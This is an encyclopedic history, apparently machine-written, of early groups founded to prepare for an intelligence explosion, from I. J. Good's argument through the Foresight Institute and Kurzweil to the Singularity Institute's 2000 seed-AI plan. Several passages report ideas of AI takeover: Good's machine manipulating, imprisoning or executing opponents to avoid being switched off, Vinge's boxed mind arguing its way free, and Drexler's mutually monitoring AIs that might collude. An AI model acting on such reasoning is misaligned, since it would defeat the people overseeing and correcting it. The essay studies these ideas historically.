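# Early organisations founded to prepare for an intelligence explosion, and their strategies

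## The idea of an intelligence explosion and the first calls to organise

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which a machine that is good at designing machines builds a better one, which does the same, and machine intelligence soon far exceeds human intelligence. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the process in 1959 and named it in 1965. For about twenty years, only a few scientists and science-fiction writers took up the idea. Between 1986 and 2015, small groups founded institutes, companies and university centres because they expected an intelligence explosion, often within their lifetimes. The best known are the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, DeepMind and OpenAI. Some founders meant to study the problem and warn others about it, while several meant to build the machine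 themselves before anyone else did.

### Good's argument

Good gave the first version of the idea in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. The printed text, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), is mostly about early neural networks and discusses the explosion in a single paragraph near the end. Good wrote that a capable enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could be put to work designing a better one. Machines would then take over the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

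He expected little warning, because a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was close to some critical size. People would then go almost at once from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He thought it more likely than not that someone would develop a really useful artificial brain within a hundred years. If so, he guessed it would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1989.

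The version that people quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and so better machines than itself, since people designed it. (Good does not spell out the part about people having designed it.)
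4. Its successors could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The later organisations spent much of their effort on how to meet that condition.

Good still badly wanted such a machine. He opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building one early. He valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated worth to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes (at least £100,000 million), though he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. He recommended both hurry and care, but did not say which should take priority if they conflicted. The organisations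 founded later split over much the same question.

### The premise about returns

Good's definition supports only one round of improvement. A machine that designs machines better than people do can presumably improve on one that people designed. But its successor might be only slightly better, and the one after that might improve by even less. The argument for an explosion therefore depends on the premise that each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to keep the process going.

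Good called the outcome unquestionable but offered very little support for the premise. His closest attempt was a reply to people who saw no point in building a machine with human intelligence when having children is a cheaper way to make human brains. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He was guessing, without giving evidence, that extra intelligence costs little to add at around the human level.

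How far design ability rises depends on how each gain compares with the one before. For example, if the first machine has an ability of 100, its successor has an ability of 110, and every later gain equals the previous gain multiplied by a fixed number *r*, then the ability after *n* generations is 100 + 10(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹).

| Value of *r* | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
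|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (shrinking returns) | 110 | 115 | 117.5 | 119.4 | 120.0 |
| 1 (constant returns) | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 200 |
| 1.5 (growing returns) | 110 | 125 | 147.5 | 231.9 | 1,233 |

If *r* is 0.5, every machine is better than the one before it, but none ever passes an ability of 120. Every line of Good's argument except the last can still be true in this case. If *r* is 1.5, the tenth successor has twelve times the ability of the original. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing premise the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If "equal" means an equal percentage, a machine that is 10% better designs a successor that is 10% better again. That corresponds to an *r* of 1.1 and an ability of about 259 after ten generations.

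The table shows the number of generations but not how long each one takes. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into two years, unless a physical limit stops the speed-up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, illustrates the effect of delay in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron in the reactor led to 1.0006 new ones. Because a small share of those neutrons came out with a delay, the reaction doubled only every two minutes, and Fermi could shut it down without hurry. If the neutrons released without delay had been enough to reach the same ratio, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to distinguish how much each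 round adds from how quickly the rounds follow one another, and does not claim that minds behave like uranium.

Yudkowsky gives arguments in both directions about the size of the return. For many problems in computer science, a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. A machine that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself might then get back only something like the logarithm of *w*. If *w* is a million, the first round returns about 13.8, and reinvesting that adds roughly 0.00001 to the next return. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle".

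Yudkowsky sets the history of human evolution against this argument. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder over that period. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains, whereas a machine could. Yudkowsky favours high returns but admits that the evolutionary comparison is very simplified. Another weakness is that it concerns blind selection acting on brains, so it applies to engineers or machines rewriting software only if what was hard for evolution is also hard for them. He presents the size of the returns as an open problem. Forty-eight years after Good's paper, the people who had founded organisations on its conclusion were still relying on a quantity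 that nobody had measured.

### An association that nobody formed

Good made the first proposal to organise in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), where he called for an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He again suggested that the machine would arrive within a few decades. Even if the chance of it coming soon was small, he wrote, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. Luke Muehlhauser reprints the central passages of the paper in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline he compiled while running the Singularity Institute.

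Good had also considered the most obvious safeguard, switching the machine off. He pointed out that the machine could recommend who should operate it and that they be paid well, and could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed, and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians.

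No association followed. The Foresight Institute opened in 1986, sixteen years after the proposal, and focused mainly on nanotechnology. The Singularity Institute, probably the first organisation devoted chiefly to machine superintelligence, was founded thirty years after the proposal. In between, individual writers developed the subject, and some sketched strategies that later groups would adopt. Good suggested in 1982 that, since philosophers had not settled ethics in 2,500 years, people might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence but that people should build them anyway, because a culture that stops growing will eventually meet a virus or an asteroid it cannot handle. Both men favoured building the machines over waiting, and neither proposal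 includes much about how to control them.

### Vinge's essay and the extropians

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, did the most of any writer to spread the idea. The bibliography on his web page lists a January 1983 opinion column in *Omni* magazine as his first piece in print on what he called the Singularity. He made the full case ten years later at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) opens with the prediction that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

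The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to a remark of John von Neumann's about accelerating technology in general, and some writers still use it that way. Vinge meant something narrower, the creation of intelligence greater than human, and the early organisations mostly followed him. He listed four routes to it:

- computers that "awake" and are superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users;
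- interfaces between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought they might well be easier than building an artificial mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He suggested practical projects, such as chess tournaments open to human-computer teams. Nearly all the organisations later founded to prepare for superhuman intelligence focused on artificial intelligence instead.

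Vinge thought that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anybody's tool. He expected laws against building it to fail, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Locking the machine up would also fail, he argued, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to think up helpful advice that would also set it free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, and competition would then favour models without them.

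Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the hardware of the day could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress might stall before the Singularity was reached. But if it was possible, he saw no way to prevent it and thought people could only set its initial conditions. This offers slim hope, but it is also a reason to found an organisation, because if people can influence how the event starts, it matters a good deal who is prepared for it.

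Several future founders met while discussing these ideas on the extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. The extropians were transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute, joined the list in 1995, and Yudkowsky was posting there as a teenager in the mid-1990s. Muehlhauser also names Ben Goertzel, who later founded several AI ventures, among those who developed the list's ideas in public. The subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so historians can see little of what they argued about before 1996.

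A later exchange survives from September 1998, in which Hal Finney, Robin Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued with Vinge over how fast progress would go once superhuman minds existed. Hanson, an economist, pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that the large gains in computer speed in the twentieth century had done little to accelerate it. Finney replied that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter. Hanson also complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it. One of the participants had an institute by 2000.

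### What a founder had to decide

The mailing list and the groups that grew out of it left behind several terms. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI that can learn and solve problems across most fields, as people can. *Superintelligence* is an intelligence far above the best human minds in nearly every field. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in Good's argument applied to a single machine, in which an AI improves its own design and uses the improved design to improve itself further. Yudkowsky's term *seed AI* refers to a first program, less able than a person, built to redesign itself until it surpasses people. A founder who believes in seed AI can hope that a small team will be enough, because the team has to write only that first program.

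In the 1998 discussion, Vinge divided the possible futures into no Singularity, a *soft takeoff* and a *hard takeoff*. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability in days, weeks or months, too fast for others to react. In terms of the example above, it requires both high returns and short generations. When asked to bet, Vinge called the bet foolish but said the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff spread over many small networked devices. He thought the second most likely outcome was no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage such complex software.

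*First-mover advantage* is the power over later events that falls to whoever builds the first self-improving or superhuman AI. The idea is older than any of the organisations. In a passage from 1966 that Muehlhauser reprints, a writer named Cade predicted that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would quickly rise to world domination, and that the process would end in "a single supreme central authority" for the whole Earth. (Bostrom later called a world order with one decision-making agency at the top a *singleton*.)

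The size of the advantage again depends on the returns. If a rival runs two generations behind the leader and *r* is 0.5, the leader's ability after ten generations is 119.98 and the rival's is 119.92, so being first makes almost no difference. With *r* at 1.5, the figures are 1,233 and 593. Whether a twofold lead in ability would let its owner dictate to everyone else is a separate question. Hanson and Yudkowsky would spend years disputing how fast a takeoff would be and whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

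Anyone who founded an organisation on these premises had to choose its mission, its source of money and its method of preparing, and had to judge whether being first would determine the outcome. Each of these decisions affected the others. A founder who thinks the first machine will determine the outcome has a strong reason to build it, but building costs more than writing papers, and the investors who can pay for it may want a product. If the founder instead expects a slow and widely shared takeoff, there is time to study the problem and publish, but it is harder to explain to donors why the work is urgent.

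Between the opening of the Foresight Institute in 1986 and the announcement of OpenAI in December 2015, founders faced these choices more or less from scratch. They had to decide what to do about a machine that nobody was visibly close to building. Before 1986 there were only writers and Good's unanswered proposal. People who started AI laboratories after 2015 had well-funded competitors to think about from their first day, whatever they believed about Good's argument.

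## The Foresight Institute and other groups that set out to prepare the public

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom. He called the ones that could copy themselves replicators. He thought assemblers could make almost anything cheaply, from rocket engines to devices that repair human cells, but that the wrong kind of replicator could reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986. According to MIT Technology Review, their stated goal was to organise discussion of a change they considered inevitable. They did not set out to build assemblers or thinking machines themselves.

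Most of the Foresight Institute's work was on nanotechnology, but its own history describes both artificial general intelligence and atomically precise manufacturing as central to the founding vision. That history dates from about thirty years after the founding, and nobody at Foresight would have used the term AGI in 1986, but Drexler's book supports this account. He gave AI most of a chapter and returned to it in his chapters on danger and strategy. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, wrote the foreword, and the Foresight Institute (1988) listed him in its newsletter as one of four advisers.

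### Machines that design machines

Drexler separated *technical AI*, which deals with the physical world and leads to automated engineering, from *social AI*, which deals with human minds and might pass for a person in conversation. He expected technical AI to have the greater effect on technology and thought it might be easier to develop, since an engineering system does not have to imitate a person. He wrote that software would eventually create bold new designs without human help, and that it "doesn't really matter" whether most people called it intelligent.

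His main evidence was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat and others developed at Stanford University. EURISKO applied rules of thumb and also invented and rated new ones, so it could improve how it searched. Lenat gave it a battle simulator and the two hundred pages of rules for a futuristic naval war game, and let it design fleets overnight. In the mornings he culled the designs and guided the program. The resulting fleet won every round of the 1981 national tournament. A very different fleet won in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules.

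This is fairly weak evidence for fully automated engineering. The game had fixed rules, the simulator could score any design immediately, and Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the result. He also had to correct a fault in EURISKO. One of its rules reached the highest possible rating because it was falsely listed as a co-discoverer of every valuable conjecture, and Lenat had to add more rules to get rid of rules like it.

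Drexler had a second route that needed no clever programming. Molecular machines would map the brain cell by cell, and engineers would copy its structure in faster hardware without having to understand it. Experimental electronic switches responded a hundred million times faster than synapses, and electronic signals travelled a million times faster than signals in nerves, so he estimated that a brainlike device would think about a million times faster than a brain. In his example, a block the size of a coffee mug, with three tons of cooling water running through it every minute, does a human engineer's yearly work every ten seconds. (The sum is right, given the million. A year of eight-hour days is about 10.5 million seconds.)

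Drexler expected the two technologies to speed each other up, because automated engineers would help design the first assemblers and assemblers would then build much faster computers. He also wrote that AI systems able to build better AI systems would allow "an explosion of capability with effects hard to anticipate". This is close to Good's argument, except that Drexler expected many fields of technology to advance quickly to the limits set by natural law and stop there. These limits matter for strategy because a defence that reaches them cannot become obsolete, but a rival who reaches them a few years later will have caught up.

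### The leading force

Drexler wrote that "the hand that rocks the AI cradle may well rule the world". In chapters 11 and 12 he argued for what to do with that power, and he spent much of the argument rejecting alternatives. He argued that scientists who refused to do dangerous research would leave it to others, and that a national ban would let a more repressive state take the lead. Nobody could verify a worldwide ban, because replicators are microscopic and AI software is intangible. Enforcing one by conquest would mean occupying countries with nuclear weapons. A balance of power would not be stable either, since with swift replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He thought joint development with the Soviet Union was more practical than it sounded, but if both sides had the weapons and neither had a defence, each might be tempted to strike first.

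Someone would therefore get there first, and Drexler called that party the "leading force". He assumed that a government or an alliance would control it. He wanted it to be the democracies, which he judged to be ahead already in software and biotechnology. His plan for them went roughly as follows:

1. The democracies keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution".
2. They build the first assemblers in isolation and keep the details secret, perhaps destroying the records of how they did it.
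3. They give everyone safe versions. Limited assemblers make only what their designers have programmed them to make. Sealed laboratories the size of a thumb let anyone experiment, and burn their own contents if someone tries to open them. Other groups then have less reason to develop assemblers independently.
4. With the time this buys, they develop *active shields*, automated defences that work somewhat like an immune system and protect people without threatening anyone.

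The earlier steps are meant to make the fourth possible. Drexler thought that a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. He therefore expected a period in which attack was possible but defence was not, and he wanted a careful party to be the only one with the technology during that time. He also saw a use for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" of threats until the defences were ready. Nick Bostrom later gave the name *differential technological development* to the general policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.

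### What the leader would need

The leader has to finish the shields before it loses its lead, and Drexler's argument that this is possible depends on fast automated engineers. He reasoned that if they work a million times faster than people, they could do a million years' worth of engineering in one year. A thousandfold speedup would give only a thousand years' worth, and nobody knows how much a reliable shield would take.

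Higher speed also makes small differences between rivals more dangerous. At a millionfold speed-up, a rival who starts one day late is about 2,700 years of engineering behind, and a leader who pauses for a day to check something gives up just as much. The leader can be careful without losing the lead only if the nearest rival is far behind.

The leading force also has to know that it is ahead, which looks like the weakest point in the plan. Drexler rejected treaties because inspectors could never rule out that a laboratory somewhere was on the verge of a breakthrough. The leading force would have the same difficulty. It could not feel comfortable about a lead it could not measure, and Drexler wrote that "if we felt we might lose the race, we might well panic".

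Drexler wrote that if the outcome of an arms race were in doubt, the leading force would likely use its strength to ensure that no opponent caught up. He also wanted it to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. These aims seem to conflict, because a country can catch up by doing research inside its own borders. He had already warned that the Soviet leadership might respond to a secret crash programme by attacking while it still could, and a government that expected the leader to hold it back permanently would have a similar motive. His answer was to build institutions with checks and balances, keep them as open as their mission allowed, and offer the Soviets a role. But the second step of the plan calls for secrecy, so outsiders would have to trust much that they could not check.

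Mark Gubrud criticised this part of the strategy in a security paper in the Foresight Institute's archives. He argued that a failure to consider alternatives to unilateral "peace through strength" was putting the world on course for another world war. Drexler had considered several alternatives but quickly gave up on most of them. Gubrud preferred an international security system with arms control and verification. He admitted that this would require unprecedented cooperation and would be prone to collapse if nations kept threatening one another, so his plan also depends on states behaving much better than usual.

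Even Drexler's own circle did not hold for long to his idea of the democracies as a single leading force. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which he and Peterson wrote with Gayle Pergamit, contains a scenario, available online in the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, in which Japan is ahead, Europe watches its progress with hostility, and the United States trails and then speeds up. Military strategists on all sides play out nanotechnology wars and "come away shaken". If the democracies race one another, none of them has the comfortable lead.

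Drexler argues mainly by analogy that shields are possible. Cells resist viruses and police resist criminals, and in each case the defender has the advantage of home ground. The comparison with immunity is weaker than it looks, because a species can survive an epidemic that kills many of its members. Drexler thought a single speck of the wrong replicator could be enough to destroy all life, so a shield would have to work everywhere from the start.

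Drexler applied the same reasoning to AI and suggested that AI systems could control other AI systems. To make them trustworthy, he relied on redundancy, meaning several systems, preferably of different design, that check one another. His example was a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to repair. With six cables the bridge lasts about ten years, and with ten it lasts over ten million. A reader later noticed a problem with the arithmetic. On the simplest assumptions, ten cables should last about 30 billion years, so the mistake does not hurt his point. The gain depends on the cables breaking independently. Drexler knew this, which is why he recommended different designs, but intelligent machines that are supposed to watch one another might cooperate instead, which cables cannot do.

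### What educating people was meant to achieve

Drexler thought people could do little to slow technology down but could "speed the growth of foresight". If a democracy led, its policy would depend partly on what officials, experts and voters believed. He feared that sincere people would use up their energy campaigning for bans. He hoped a growing community would work out sound policies and discredit bad ones, and he did not think everyone had to understand the problem.

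He proposed a procedure for this, called the *fact forum*. Each side in a technical dispute would list what it saw as the key facts in order of importance. They would then argue, cross-examine each other and negotiate in the open under a referee, who would look for agreement. The result would be a summary of what was known and what was not. He also wanted a system of linked electronic documents in which readers could see which arguments had already been refuted.

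Foresight published newsletters, held meetings and gave prizes. Its first research conference, in Palo Alto in October 1989, drew 150 people from three continents, according to the Foresight Institute's *1989*. Ralph Merkle spoke there on how to control self-replicating systems. From 1993 Foresight awarded Feynman Prizes for progress towards building with atomic precision. In 1996 it added a grand prize of $250,000 for the first team to build both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. The grand prize was still unclaimed about twenty years later.

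For much of its history, the Foresight Institute tried to influence the policies of great powers on the budget of a small office. Much of its money came from enthusiasts. Members called Senior Associates pledged five years of support, and two entrepreneurs, James Von Ehr and Marc Arnold, paid for the grand prize. On its tax form for 2013, Foresight reported programme expenses of only $166,908, including $22,528 for prizes. Its income in 2024 was $9.36 million, according to ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, but it had only recently grown to that scale.

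The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Challenge Grant for 2004*, an appeal for donations, said that the institute had achieved its initial goal, since people were now discussing nanotechnology in the news, in popular fiction and in business meetings. The next goal was to make molecular nanotechnology happen "sooner rather than later". This fits awkwardly with the institute's founding aim of helping foresight catch up with technology. Hurrying would make sense if it especially helped the most careful developers, but anyone could download the technical roadmap that Foresight released with the Battelle research institute in 2007 for free.

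Most of the attention also went to a broader definition of nanotechnology, which covered almost any work at scales of up to 100 nanometres and caught on with governments. Foresight's history describes how concern about the dangers helped to push Drexler's version out of the United States' national nanotechnology programme. The image of "gray goo", a mass of replicators eating the living world, did much to discredit his proposal. Scientists did not want to be blamed for a danger they considered impossible, and many declined to take the rest of the proposal seriously. Drexler later replaced the free-moving assemblers with a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven, which he considered safer and more efficient. Much later, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that atomically precise manufacturing received little explicit attention in universities and that experts had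 not agreed on whether it was feasible.

Foresight made the word "nanotechnology" famous, but its most vivid warning helped to discredit the idea among the experts it most needed to convince. It has been better at judging technical work. It gave a prize in 1995 to Nadrian Seeman, who founded structural DNA nanotechnology, and one in 2007 to Fraser Stoddart, who shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on molecular machines. These prizes show that Foresight could recognise good chemistry, but they are little evidence that anyone is better prepared.

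In AI, Foresight's clearest effect was to bring people together. Robin Hanson had met Drexler in 1984 and read an early draft of *Engines of Creation*. The first post on Foresight's news blog, in May 2000, announced a new version of Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI. At a Foresight gathering that month, Yudkowsky and two others discussed starting what became the Singularity Institute. Foresight did not hold a conference on how AGI and molecular manufacturing might advance each other until 2010, twenty-four years after Drexler had written about the subject.

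### The transhumanist societies

The philosopher Max More and his associates formed the Extropy Institute in 1991, the same year the extropians mailing list began. Its members shared Drexler's hopes for nanotechnology, life extension and machine intelligence, which made them a very receptive audience for him. But in August 1999 someone on the list asked what an "active shield" was. Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Active Shield Concepts*, replied that he had not read the book in a while but thought it was something that responds to a threat, like an airbag or a fabric that stiffens when something sharp hits it. His description covers the automatic response but leaves out the strategy, in which the leading force uses shields to make the whole world safe from replicators. This is only one exchange, but it suggests that enthusiasm for the technology spread more easily than Drexler's plan for surviving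 it.

Bostrom and another philosopher, David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 because they wanted a more mature and academically respectable version of transhumanism than the one on the mailing list. Bostrom wrote its main explanatory document, *The Transhumanist FAQ*, with suggestions from more than fifty people. Neither society set out to build an AI. Bostrom later took the association's approach of winning over academics much further at Oxford.

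### Kurzweil and Singularity University

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, reached far more people than any of these groups. He was a Foresight Senior Associate, and the Foresight Institute passed on a report of his talk at its 2000 nanotechnology conference. He predicted that exponential progress would allow people to merge with machines, think faster and resist disease. A graduate student told him this was "the most hideous message that has been proposed in human history". Most of the audience giggled at this and seemed unalarmed.

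Kurzweil used the word "Singularity" for technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history, a broader meaning than Vinge's. In Strickland's summary (*At the New Singularity University, Ray Kurzweil Will Train Young Futurists*, 2009), Kurzweil expected machines cleverer than people to design still cleverer ones while also dealing with hunger and disease. This includes Good's feedback loop, but Kurzweil treated the Singularity as the continuation of a long exponential trend across many technologies, in which people would improve themselves along with their machines.

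On Kurzweil's view, being first matters much less. Suppose the best available ability doubles every year and a rival is six months behind. The leader is then about 1.4 times as capable as the rival, and that ratio stays the same. If ability instead doubles every week, as it might in a hard takeoff, a six-month lead amounts to 26 doublings, which makes the leader some 67 million times as capable. Kurzweil also expects ordinary people to keep upgrading, which would leave no large population at the old human level for a single machine to overpower.

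This picture assumes that people can keep up. Kurzweil expected progress to accelerate, with ever shorter doubling times, so a lag that is harmless at first could become decisive later. Upgrading a brain may also be much slower than upgrading a program. If so, machines without a human part would pull ahead of merged humans, and whoever controlled the best of those machines would be back in the position of Drexler's leading force. Kurzweil accepted that there was some danger, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he answers "Yeah, basically" when an imaginary reader asks whether humanity is risking its survival for these benefits.

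Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize Foundation, read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and proposed to Kurzweil over dinner that they start a university. They founded Singularity University in 2008 (Singularity University, *Who founded Singularity?*). NASA hosted the founding conference that September at its Ames Research Center in California, and later clarified that its staff were not among the founders (NASA, 2009). Google gave $1 million, and a nine-week course cost $25,000 (Digital Trends, *From Google and NASA Singularity U*). The first session was to have about forty students (Scientific American, *Singularity University*), so full fees would have brought in another $1 million. Each sum is about six times what Foresight spent on its programmes in 2013.

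Accounts of the school's purpose differed. Gelles (2009) reported in the *Financial Times* that it would prepare scientists for an era when machines become cleverer than people. Diamandis, in the Huffington Post's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), wrote of leaders who would develop fast-moving technologies and apply them to "humanity's grand challenges", and Kurzweil mentioned health, poverty and democratisation. Diamandis and Kurzweil were describing a programme for using new technology well, which has little to do with how to control a superintelligence or who should build one. If Kurzweil was right about the transition, their approach is reasonable enough, since there is no single moment to prepare for and the best preparation is for many people to learn to use the tools.

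The school was a non-profit until about 2011 and later became a company. It also bought the Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute had started. When a reporter from MIT Technology Review (2017) visited, the school was charging executives $14,000 for a week-long course that it ran several times a year. The 90 executives attending came from 26 countries and worked in finance, energy and other sectors. A lecturer told them that the memo proposing the World Wide Web had done more to change the world than the fall of the Berlin Wall.

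## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2003: a plan to build the first self-improving AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later became Sabine Atkins. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000, about two months after the Foresight gathering where the idea came up. The Atkinses supplied the early money. Until 2006, the institute's tax forms gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The three founders meant to bring about the change themselves, whereas Foresight and the transhumanist societies had tried to prepare people for a change that somebody else would bring about.

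Yudkowsky had already published a design sketch for a seed AI, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in 1998. The next year he started a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to cause the Singularity on purpose. On 1 January 2000 he posted a much longer document about strategy, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). It called for an institute, estimated its costs and listed the technologies the institute would have to build on the way to a greater-than-human mind. The plan is part business proposal and part manifesto, and it covers topics from software patents to what to do after a nuclear war.

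### A deadline set by nanotechnology

Yudkowsky had been thinking about nanotechnology since he was eleven, and he considered it the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. In the plan, he predicted that its invention would soon lead to nuclear war, war with nanotechnological weapons or something worse. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limits that made their use unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack such limits. He expected the world to be destroyed if nobody intervened. He wanted a mind smarter than any person, and powerful enough to prevent this, to exist before the weapons did.

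He compared technologies by their CRNS ("current rate, no Singularity") time, the date each would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others on his list came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020, and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040. He thought extra money and programmers could speed AI up fairly easily, so it might make up the ten-year gap with nanotechnology. He ruled out uploading because it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and harder to speed up than AI.

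This is how Yudkowsky arrived at 2010 as the target for finishing the project, with 2005 as the safer choice. He did not think either date was the most likely. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which announced the plan, gave the 2010 target on the assumption that work would start soon.

The target therefore depended on when nanotechnology would arrive and had little to do with how hard AI is. Yudkowsky had based the nanotechnology date on experts' guesses, including Drexler's guess of 2015, quoted in *Wired*, and had moved it earlier after reading about new breakthroughs and investments. He admitted that he found it hard to picture the descent into war and could not find an account of which capabilities would come at which stage. If nanotechnology was thirty years further off, ordinary progress would produce AI long before it, and the main reason to hurry would disappear.

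Rival AI projects hardly figure in the plan. Yudkowsky did not worry about other people copying his AI designs, because he thought anyone bright enough to build them without his help was also bright enough to make their own strategic decisions. He also argued that people who preferred uploading should not sabotage AI, since the quarrel would delay both and make nanotechnological war more likely. "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," he wrote about the kind of Singularity people would get. On this view, it hardly matters which team builds AI as long as it comes before the weapons, which makes sense only if almost any superintelligence would be a good one.

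### From programming tools to a mind

Yudkowsky thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. He wanted to copy the growth of the World Wide Web, in which small teams wrote the core technology and the rest of the world filled it in. The core of the AI would be open-source, meaning that anyone could use the code for free, read it and submit changes. To get enough volunteers he needed users, and to get users he needed a product. The plan went roughly as follows:

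1. The institute writes *Flare*, a new programming language. This is the easiest project, and it attracts the first volunteers.
2. The institute writes *Aicore*, a general framework for reasoning. Outside programmers add modules for particular subjects, such as chess, stock control or share prices, and the framework gives each module the ability to plan, predict and learn.
3. Companies adopt Aicore because it makes software cheaper to write and fix. An industry grows up around it, and copies of the program share useful discoveries over the internet.
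4. Aicore gets good enough at reading and rewriting programs, down to machine code, to improve its own code.
5. A central team turns the best version into *Elisson*, the seed AI, and explains its whole design to it, including the reasons for each part.
6. When Elisson looks capable of going all the way, the institute quietly rents the best available supercomputer for a few days, for a couple of million dollars, and runs it.

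The product and the seed AI would both depend on the ability to understand code. People have a part of the brain that specialises in vision but none for computer code, so Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter filling in a picture dot by dot. An AI with a module for code could directly notice what a program was doing. This would make it useful to any company that employs programmers, and a machine needs the same skill to redesign itself. Yudkowsky believed that information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving could fund an industry.

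Yudkowsky's best evidence was EURISKO, the program that had won the naval war game for Lenat. He called it the only attempt so far at a true artificial mind, and thought that Aicore could at least match it. But he had planned the route by working backwards from the seed AI, and very little of the plan had got beyond notes. He had no finished design for Flare and accused himself of "aggravated vaporware". The first version of Aicore was "simply an idea". He allowed four years to attract a substantial number of users, which left six years for everything else, and he called all his development times wild guesses.

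He expected the last stage to go fast, because an AI near the human level would start the feedback loop that Good had described. As evidence that a little extra intelligence makes a big difference at this level, he cited the "historical fact" that modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals. There is no evidence of how well Neanderthals could program, so the comparison adds little support to the premise about returns, which Good had also taken for granted. If the AI stalled at the human level, he thought the institute would probably have to "go public" reluctantly and hope for the best.

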